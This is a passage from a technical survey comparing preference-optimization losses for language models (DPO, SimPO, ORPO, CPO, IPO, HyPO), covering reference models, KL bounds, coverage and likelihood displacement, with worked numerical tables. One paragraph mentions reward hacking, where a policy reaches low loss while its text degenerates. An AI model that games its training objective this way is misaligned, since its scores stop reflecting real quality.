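|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell |

A supervised term therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely, because a strong enough odds-ratio term can outweigh it. Hong and colleagues highlight ORPO models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, trained with λ, the weight on the odds-ratio term, between 0.1 and 0.25.

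ORPO uses odds instead of plain probabilities because the odds ratio reaches a given value with a smaller gap between the two responses' values of p. Suppose p is 0.5 for the preferred response and the log ratio has to reach 2. With plain probabilities, the dispreferred response's p must fall to 0.07, but with odds, 0.12 is enough. In the ORPO paper's test on UltraFeedback, a loss with plain probabilities quickly pushed the log-probabilities of dispreferred responses below −4, while the odds version did so only after the model had begun to overfit. The advantage shrinks when the text is hard to predict, because when both values of p are small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the two ratios are nearly the same.

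ORPO may not work best when started from the base model. When Meng and colleagues compared methods, they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods because this gave better results than starting from base models.

### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, introduced CPO for machine translation. It adds a supervised term to the bare reference-free loss and doesn't divide by length:

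$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

where Δ_θ is again the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses.

CPO's supervised term comes from a limit on a forward KL that measures how far the policy is from the distribution of preferred translations. The term therefore anchors the policy to the preferred training data, not to the starting model. It doesn't directly protect abilities that the data doesn't exercise, and neither does ORPO's supervised term.

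Xu and colleagues also prove that the reference-free part of their loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is an ideal model that matches the preferred data. The theorem therefore doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO when the reference is an SFT model.

### The two policies under each loss

In the earlier example, two policies had the same DPO loss, although one made the preferred response more likely and the other made it less likely. The table gives their losses under the reference-free methods, for responses of ten tokens each. SimPO uses β = 2 and γ = 1, ORPO uses λ = 0.1, and DPO and CPO use β = 0.1.

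| | Preferred | Dispreferred | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −20 | −18 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 2.08 | 20.80 |
| Policy 1 | −15 | −23 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.53 | 15.37 |
| Policy 2 | −25 | −33 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 2.54 | 25.37 |

For policy 1, the average log-probabilities are −1.5 and −2.3, so SimPO's reward difference is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting γ leaves 0.6, and −log σ(0.6) is 0.44. For policy 2, the averages are −2.5 and −3.3, which also differ by 0.8, so the loss is again 0.44. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, can stay the same when both responses become less probable.

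The two policies' ORPO losses differ almost entirely because of the supervised term, which is 1.5 for policy 1 and 2.5 for policy 2. The odds-ratio term adds only 0.03 or 0.04. Policy 2 has a higher ORPO loss than the starting model, and the same is true for CPO. For this pair, having a supervised term matters more than having a reference model.

SimPO's loss stays the same when the average log-probabilities per token of both responses change by the same amount. If the responses differ in length, an equal change in their total log-probabilities does change the loss. Suppose the preferred response has 10 tokens, the dispreferred one has 20, and both totals fall by 10. The averages fall by 1 and 0.5, so the reward difference falls and the loss rises.

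A loss can also respond to the absolute level without a supervised term. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, found that SimPO's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, was very sensitive to γ and that the effect varied between models. They proposed a loss with neither β nor γ, −p_θ(y_w | x) + p_θ(y_l | x), where p is again the geometric mean. It gives −0.12 for policy 1 and −0.05 for policy 2. The ratio between the two values of p is the same for both policies, but the difference is smaller for policy 2 because both of its values are lower. The loss also pushes the dispreferred response down in proportion to its p, so the push weakens as that response becomes unlikely. The case against SimPO is weaker than the case for the new loss because it relies on MT-Bench, which Meng and colleagues found separates preference-training methods poorly.

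### Savings in time and memory

When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took roughly 20 percent less time and used about 10 percent less peak memory per GPU than a standard implementation of DPO.

These savings are smaller than some descriptions imply. Xu and colleagues write that DPO needs twice the memory and twice the processing time because it uses two models. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per pair for DPO and two for ORPO. A forward pass is a run of one model over one response. But training also requires backward passes, which compute the gradient for the policy and usually take about twice as long as forward passes. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, DPO takes four units per response, including one for the reference model, and a reference-free method takes three. The saving is therefore about 25 percent, close to the measured figure.

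The frozen reference also takes up less memory than the policy, which needs room for gradients and other training data as well as its weights. The estimate that a reference model doubles memory use is more accurate when developers train only a few parameters. Xu and colleagues updated 0.1 percent of their model's parameters, so most of the memory went to the weights. ORPO can save more than SimPO when it also replaces the supervised fine-tuning stage.

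### A uniform reference and an entropy bonus

Leaving out the reference has the same effect on the bare loss as using a reference that gives every response the same probability, because its two log-probabilities cancel. This makes it possible to work out which RLHF objective a reference-free loss corresponds to. If there are N possible responses, a uniform reference U gives each a probability of 1/N, and the reverse KL becomes

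$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, U) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{1/N} = \log N - H(\pi)$$

H is the entropy, −Σ π log π, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. Subtracting β times this KL from the reward is therefore the same, apart from a constant, as adding β times the entropy, which rewards the policy for being more random.

Liu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the bare loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used this result to ground SimPO in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established approach that adds the same bonus. Their derivation follows DPO's, except that the best policy, π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), has no reference probability. Solving for the reward gives β log π*(y | x) + β log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry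 model compares two responses, which leaves the bare loss.

A uniform reference can change the best policy considerably. The table uses the three-response example from DPO's derivation, with β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Original reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Best policy with that reference | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Best policy with a uniform reference | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

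Response C is unlikely under the original reference, which keeps its probability down to 0.32. With a uniform reference, the probabilities depend only on the reward, and C's rises to 0.67. With real text, most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a uniform reference gives each of them the same probability as a sensible answer, so only the reward can make the sensible answer more likely.

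DPO and reference-free methods differ most clearly when the preferences contain no information. Suppose the reference model gives two responses log-probabilities of −20 and −18, and the preference labels split evenly between them. DPO's average loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference's gap of −2. Without a reference, the average loss is lowest when the policy makes the two responses equally likely. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) derives a general version of this result for outputs of equal length. Under its assumptions, balanced preferences move a reference-free policy toward a uniform distribution and a reference-based policy toward the reference.

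The theory covers only part of SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün describe length normalization and the target margin as practical additions that don't follow from the derivation. The theory does cover the bare loss without them, but that loss performs worse. When Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model with the bare loss, its outputs were about twice as long as those of a DPO model and more than three times as long as before training. The best value of β was 100, and they suggest that the extra entropy helped prevent degeneration. The high β may also have helped by nearly stopping training on a pair as soon as the policy ranks it correctly, since at β = 100 a pair's weight drops below 0.01 once the preferred response is ahead by 0.05.

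### Tests of the entropy bonus in online training

Training on fixed pairs never computes an entropy, just as DPO never computes a KL divergence. To test the entropy bonus directly, Çağatan and Akgün used it in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. A reward model scored each summary, and GPT-4o-mini compared the finished policy's summaries with those in the dataset. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, and others replaced it with a bonus of −(β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x), with six values of β.

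| Parameters | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| 2.8 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6.9 billion | Stable | Over-optimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the bonus. In the stable runs with the smallest model, the policy improved on the SFT model, but it did about as well without the bonus. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong and fall in the stable ones. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT starting point, even with very tight limits on the size of each policy update.

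Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. Suppose the policy begins to write strange text whose tokens have an average log-probability of −5 under the policy and −9 under the reference. A KL penalty subtracts 4β per token from the objective, because the text is much more likely under the policy than under the reference. An entropy bonus adds 5β per token for the same text, because its tokens are improbable under the policy. As the policy drifts further from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, but the entropy bonus does not depend on where the policy started.

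They also tried penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it. This made the smallest model stable at the learning rate where the bonus had failed, which suggests that the bonus contributed to the failure. At 2.8 billion parameters, however, small penalties stalled learning and larger ones led to over-optimization. The study covers one task with a single run per setting, so the middle-sized model's odd behavior could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure of all three sizes at the higher learning rate.

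### Why SimPO can work without a KL penalty

SimPO avoids some of this danger because it trains on a fixed set of responses rather than on responses the policy generates during training. Meng and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out a KL penalty: the learning rate is small, the preference data covers diverse domains and tasks, and large language models are robust enough to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

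The learning rate has the most direct support. Meng and colleagues used rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for SimPO, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning. Çağatan and Akgün trained the smallest Pythia model with SimPO on the summarization data at 10⁻⁶, a rate that works for DPO. The model over-optimized at every value of the margin γ, with extreme drops in log-probability that were worse for larger margins. SimPO worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. A low learning rate can thus partly replace a reference model, but no single value is safe for every model, since Meng and colleagues chose 10⁻⁶ for the chat version of Llama-3-8B.

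That contrast fits the other two grounds as well, since Llama-3-8B is a much stronger model and UltraFeedback is far more varied than a set of Reddit summaries. But both the model and the data differ, so the comparison can't show which matters. In their supporting KL measurements, Meng and colleagues varied β but not the learning rate or the data.

Çağatan and Akgün add that the target margin may partly replace the reference. DPO subtracts β times the reference gap from the policy's term, and SimPO subtracts γ in the same place. During DPO training of the smallest Pythia model, the average reference gap in each batch stayed within a narrow range. They take this as a sign that the reference mainly supplies a bounded margin, but a batch average doesn't show how the gap differs between pairs. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Liu and colleagues found that two SFT models used as references gave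 the preferred response the higher log-probability only about 44 percent of the time. More than half of the reference gaps were therefore negative, while γ is positive for every pair. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that a fixed margin can't adjust to each pair as a reference does.

Meng and colleagues caution that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the policy reaches a low loss while its text degenerates. This would not show up in the loss alone, because the loss depends only on the gap between average log-probabilities. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, and the KL they measured on preferred responses was fairly small.

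## Does DPO's reference term keep the trained model close to the reference?

DPO's loss does not contain the KL penalty of RLHF, although some papers still describe it as if it did. *P²-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that take images and text, says that a KL penalty holds the policy near the reference, so training stalls on preferred responses the reference would almost never produce. The loss does not cause such a stall at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, however improbable its responses are. An RLHF penalty applies to any probability the policy moves onto an improbable response. DPO's loss uses the reference only to compare the two responses in a pair, so the policy can still change greatly in other ways.

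### Equal loss at different distances

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model splits nearly all its probability between A and B and gives C, an off-distribution response, a probability of 0.001. The training pairs compare only A and B, with A preferred. The table shows two policies, with β = 1 and KL in nats.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
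| Reference | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy that drops C | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.19 |
| Policy that adopts C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.223 | 2.86 |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B, so they have the same margin, log 4, and the same loss. But the second policy produces C half the time, though the reference hardly ever does. C adds 0.5 × log(0.5/0.001) = 3.11 to the second policy's KL divergence from the reference, and the slightly negative terms for A and B bring the total down to 2.86.

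If 80 percent of the labels favor A, both policies reach the lowest possible average loss, so better optimization wouldn't separate them. But their scores differ under the RLHF objective. With a reward of 1.39 for A and 0 for B and C, the first policy scores 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.19 = 0.92, and the second scores 0.4 × 1.39 − 2.86 = −2.30.

The second policy would be optimal under RLHF only if C's reward exceeded B's by 7.8. The data neither support nor contradict such a reward, because no pair contains C. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the general result that any policy that can produce the same responses as the reference is the KL-regularized optimum for its own implicit reward. A DPO model therefore solves a KL-regularized problem, but so does any such policy, however far it is from the reference.

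### Coverage and unbounded KL

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this kind of example into a general result. It depends on coverage, which measures how well the responses in the training data represent those that a policy might produce. They assume that the reference model generates the training responses. Global coverage then means that some constant C_glo satisfies

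$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could return. In the three-response example C_glo is 1,000, because no policy can give C more than a probability of 1. A weaker condition, local coverage, requires a bound on the ratio only for policies within a given reverse KL of the reference.

The theorem about DPO assumes bounded true rewards and a policy whose implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses. If global coverage fails, some policies this accurate have infinite reverse KL. The proof uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference. It starts from the best policy and lowers the implicit rewards of the first two responses by √ε each. That multiplies both probabilities by exp(−√ε/β), and the third response receives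 the probability they lose. With a reward error of √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the factor is 0.905, so the policy gives the third response 9.5 percent of the time, although the reference never gives it.

This proof shows that such policies exist, but not that DPO produces them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO would return the policy in the proof. The loss doesn't rule it out, because lowering both implicit rewards equally leaves the margin between them unchanged. Which policy training reaches depends on the optimizer and on how the model generalizes.

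The reference's zero probability for C is a second weakness, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability. Replacing the zero with a tiny probability makes the KL finite, but the KL can still be arbitrarily large. If the reference in the table gave C a probability of one in a million, the policy that adopts C would have a reverse KL of 6.3, and each further thousandfold reduction in that probability would add about 3.5.

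Song and colleagues also construct a case where the forward KL is large even though no response has zero probability. Suppose the reference gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and DPO's implicit reward for it is too high by 10. Because the response is so rare, the mean squared error is only 0.01. But with β = 0.1, the policy's odds of producing that response are e¹⁰⁰ times what they should be. The policy then produces almost nothing else, and the forward KL exceeds 90 nats.

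### Why RLHF has a bound

For RLHF, the same paper proves that if the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

This is because the reference model is itself a candidate policy and has no KL penalty. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective, so its extra reward over the reference must be at least β times its KL. That extra reward can't exceed 2R′, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The same argument applies to any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, even if it isn't exactly optimal.

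The bound is loose, since with R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 it allows 20 nats, enough to make a typical response 485 million times more likely than under the reference. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also fails if the reward model can give C an unlimited score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. By contrast, DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), grows without limit as the reference probability shrinks.

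A small reverse KL also doesn't mean that every response stays near its reference probability. If a policy makes a response e⁵⁰ times more likely than the reference does, and produces it 1 percent of the time, that response adds only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 nats to the KL. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) limit reverse KL in their method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, but they assume local coverage separately because the KL limit doesn't guarantee it.

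### Near-certain preferences

DPO's reference term can also fail to keep the model close to the reference on responses in the data. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) consider a pair of responses in which people always prefer one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. Putting that difference into the formula for the optimal policy gives the dispreferred response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as preferences become more certain.

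When each pair has only a few labels, the labels often all agree even if people's preferences are divided. If people prefer one response 80 percent of the time, three labels will all favor it about half the time, and a single label can never show disagreement. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so DPO's loss treats almost every preference as certain.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, because its reward model would need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels. In practice, developers regularize the reward model or stop training it early, so it underfits. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the final policy near the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

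Their answer is IPO, which replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the data. A probability can't exceed 1, so the reward is bounded even when the preference is certain. IPO's loss, written earlier as (m − 1)², has a finite target for every pair. Azar and colleagues write the coefficient as τ, which equals β/2 in this form. The table shows how far each method's optimum moves the log-probability gap between two responses from the reference's gap when β = 0.1.

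| Share of labels favoring the preferred response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 10.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 10 |

DPO's target is the log-odds of the preference divided by β, and it grows without limit as the preference share p approaches 100 percent. IPO's target is (2p − 1)/β, so it can't exceed 1/β.

IPO's loss controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its reference value, an objection raised in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023). In the three-response example, both policies have the same IPO loss, 0.149. Song and colleagues prove that IPO can also have unbounded reverse KL under partial coverage. This proof uses exact minimizers of the loss, so the doubt about their DPO result doesn't apply.

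Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum, but they assume that the data can contain every response the reference can produce, and that the policy produces no others. Under these assumptions, comparisons link all the responses, and the gaps between them determine the whole policy, but a response that never appears in the data has no such link.

Even when every response is available, IPO's optimum depends on how often each one appears in the comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some common patterns of preference, drawing more comparisons from the better responses makes the optimal policy more concentrated. The paper also studies repeated training, in which each round's policy supplies new responses and helps set the next reference. Because the reference moves too, limiting the policy's movement in each round doesn't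 limit its total movement. If the updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the policy itself, the process can oscillate or collapse onto a few responses.

### The conditions under which DPO does enforce the penalty

DPO enforces the penalty under the assumptions of its derivation. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policies when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their result assumes that the loss is averaged over all comparisons the data source could generate, that the preference probabilities are exact, and that the policy can take any form.

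Full coverage would help in the three-response example. Suppose the data include comparisons of A and C, and people prefer A 80 percent of the time. The policy that adopts C has an average loss of 5.15 on that comparison, when the minimum is 0.50, so training would push C's probability back down. But if the reference generates the pairs, only about one pair in 500 contains C, so a dataset with one pair per prompt will almost always miss C.

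The problem is far worse for real text. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the reference must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. If a policy could put all its probability on that response, C_glo would be at least 10⁴⁷⁰. Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is enough for DPO to do well, but their bound on the shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C_glo√ε, so it is useless when C_glo is that large. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) also judge uniform coverage of prompts and responses to be extremely hard to achieve.

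More recent guarantees rely on similar conditions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) bounds how far DPO falls short of the optimal policy, but the bound grows with the worst coverage over all the policies the model can represent. It also assumes that the optimal policy is one of them. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) obtains a guarantee for DPO by assuming bounded implicit rewards. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because a bound on β log(π/π_ref) already limits how far the policy can move.

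Parameter sharing, which these worst cases leave out, helps DPO in practice. A language model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a comparison between A and B also affects C. Song and colleagues tested this with 100 artificial responses described by 16 shared features. They trained on comparisons among 50 of the responses and left out the best one, yet both DPO and RLHF made it more likely. When they repeated the DPO test with 500 responses that had no features in common and compared only half of them, the average probability of the other half rose, although the data contained no information about their quality. Generalization can thus make up for some of the missing coverage, but nothing in the loss ensures that it favors better responses.

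### Models that can't represent the best policy

Sharing parameters breaks the assumption that the policy can take any form. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited data, exact optimization and a reference that gives every response a substantial probability. Their example has three responses and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities of the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference has θ = 0, so all three are equally likely at the start. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than the worst response.

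Working the example through with β = 1 gives these policies:

| | Best (reward 2) | Middle (reward 1) | Worst (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between middle and worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

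In the last row, DPO learns from the data that the middle response beats the worst one. It can fit this only by raising θ, which suppresses the best response and leaves the policy worse than the reference. RLHF weighs rewards by how often the policy would produce each response, so once the reward model is accurate, the result doesn't depend on the mix of comparisons.

The RLHF optimum and the bad DPO policy are equally far from the reference, with a reverse KL of about 0.27 nats each. DPO fails here by moving the policy in the wrong direction, which a limit on distance wouldn't prevent. The failure also requires an unbalanced dataset. If the pairs were sampled from a uniform reference, each comparison would appear equally often, and DPO would improve on the reference, though by less than RLHF. Public datasets built from other models' responses aren't guaranteed to have this balance.

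Gopalan and colleagues call DPO a misspecified estimator, meaning that it fits data with a family of models that doesn't contain the true one. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each training response to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. This is evidence that AuxDPO improves accuracy, but the test doesn't measure distance from the reference.

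How badly a restricted model can miss the target policy is still partly an open question. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when the model can't represent the target policy, the training objective may be flat or have several optima far apart. Its theorems assume that this doesn't happen.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) find in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that early stopping and weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero, both restrict the policies that training can reach. DPO's replacement of the reward with the policy is then no longer exact. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit DPO's overfitting. It may well keep the policy closer to the reference, but it also breaks the exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

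Hu and colleagues also prove that DPO and IPO can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. They call a policy ideal when its probabilities match the strength of people's preferences. If people prefer A to B 80 percent of the time, an ideal reference makes A four times as likely as B. At β = 1, DPO's optimum multiplies that ratio by four again, giving 16 to 1. The reference term sets how far the policy should move from the reference, and that distance is the same whether or not the reference was right. The RLHF optimum has the same formula, so a true KL penalty wouldn't prevent this.

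### Adding a real KL penalty to DPO

If DPO's reference term already kept the trained model close to the reference, adding a KL penalty would change little. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes the DPO loss plus λ times the reverse KL. Estimating the KL requires sampling new responses from the policy during training, as in RLHF, but these responses don't need labels or a reward model.

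The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Song and colleagues trained two Pythia models for one pass through the preference data, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
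| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty cut the KL by 40 percent for the smaller model and 29 percent for the larger one, and the summaries improved. The KL reductions are many times larger than the variation between seeds. The smaller model's gain in win rate is less certain, because it was 4.3 points and the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method.

Neither method kept the policy very close to the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even for the smaller model, DPO's KL implies that a typical token was at least 2.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. With HyPO the factor was at least 1.7. HyPO's KL penalty was weak, with λ at 0.0001. HyPO also had a lower KL than DPO in a longer run of five passes over the data.

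The second experiment trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback.

| | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 25.3 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| MMLU | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

HyPO did better than DPO on the chat tests, but in this experiment it also included a penalty on response length, so the KL term may not explain all of the improvement. Generating new responses increased training time to 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO on the same eight GPUs.

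The two methods scored almost the same on MMLU, GSM8K and the five-benchmark average. To save computation, Song and colleagues trained only the last four of the model's 32 layers, which limited how much either method could change the model. We therefore can't tell from the small differences whether a KL penalty protects earlier abilities when all the layers are trained.

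## Why does training lower the probability of preferred responses?

Preference training often leaves the preferred responses less probable than they were at the start, even though the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred when training has reduced the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data D has also fallen:

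$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The definition also applies to a single pair, even if the model ranks it correctly. A displaced response often remains more likely than the dispreferred one, though the model may rarely produce either.

Razin and colleagues credit six earlier papers from 2024 with observing that training can lower the probability of preferred responses. Three are *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang and colleagues, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by Tajwar and colleagues. The other three are by teams led by Lifan Yuan, Rafael Rafailov and Zhihan Liu. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*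 (2026) cites eleven papers on the effect and describes it as a tendency of DPO to take the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses to zero, which is more than the definition requires. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the effect on test data as well as on the training pairs.

### How an update can lower both probabilities

The DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as in the earlier two-policy example. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can drive the loss toward zero just by making the dispreferred response vanishingly unlikely, whatever happens to the preferred one.

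The logarithm gives the dispreferred response more influence on the loss when it is the less probable of the two. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred response 0.1, lowering the dispreferred probability slightly widens the gap between their log probabilities about four times as much as raising the preferred probability by the same amount. If the dispreferred probability is 0.01, it widens the gap about forty times as much.

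A low DPO loss doesn't require the preferred response to become more likely, but that doesn't explain why it becomes less likely. Each DPO update gives equal weight to raising the preferred response's log-probability and lowering the dispreferred one's. If the two could change independently, the preferred response's log-probability would always rise. But both depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers the dispreferred response's log-probability can lower the preferred one's too.

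Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO update on one pair moves the parameters a small distance in the direction g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx c\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

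where c is a positive number. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The preferred response therefore loses probability when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is greater than ‖g_w‖².

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1), and c is 1.

| | From raising the preferred response | From lowering the dispreferred response | Total change |
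|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred log-probability | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Dispreferred log-probability | +3 | −5 | −2 |

The gap grows by 1, which lowers the loss, but both responses become less likely. This can happen only if the dispreferred response has the larger gradient, because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Long responses tend to have large gradients because every token contributes to the gradient.

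The reference model affects only c, the size of the update, so for a single pair it can't change whether the preferred response gains or loses probability. Razin and colleagues analyze any loss that is a convex function of the policy's log-probability gap and initially favors a wider gap. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants in such a loss, so the analysis covers DPO, IPO and the bare reference-free loss. Having a reference model therefore doesn't prevent displacement.

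### One-token answers

To find out which pairs have this problem, Razin and colleagues analyze how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary also has a vector W_z, its unembedding. The inner product of W_z and h is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues treat each hidden embedding as if training could adjust it directly, and they assume very small updates.

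With a single prompt and one-token answers, training moves the hidden state h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also changes the scores of all other tokens. A token's score rises most if its unembedding points in that direction, which can be quite different from the direction of the preferred token's unembedding.

In the table's invented example, training favors "No" over "Never". The first coordinate of each unembedding is positive for agreement and negative for disagreement, and the second stands for other differences in meaning. The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (1, 1), so h moves in that direction.

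| | No (preferred) | Never (dispreferred) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Change in score | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Probability before | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Probability after | 0.515 | 0.009 | 0.476 |

"No" was 8 times as likely as "Never" and is now 59 times as likely, so the loss has fallen. But training the model away from "Never" has also made it less likely to disagree in general, and "Yes" has gained most of the probability that "No" and "Never" lost.

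For one-token answers, the theorem states that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_w, W_l \rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the two answers' unembeddings are. The sum is large when the update boosts tokens that already have high probability.

Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability in this setting if h stays fixed and training changes only the unembeddings, so the loss depends on h changing. This counts against the "squeezing effect", an explanation that Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024. In their account, lowering the probability of one response moves that probability mainly to responses that are already likely. But they studied a model with a fixed h, where training raises the preferred token's probability by more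 than any squeezing lowers it.

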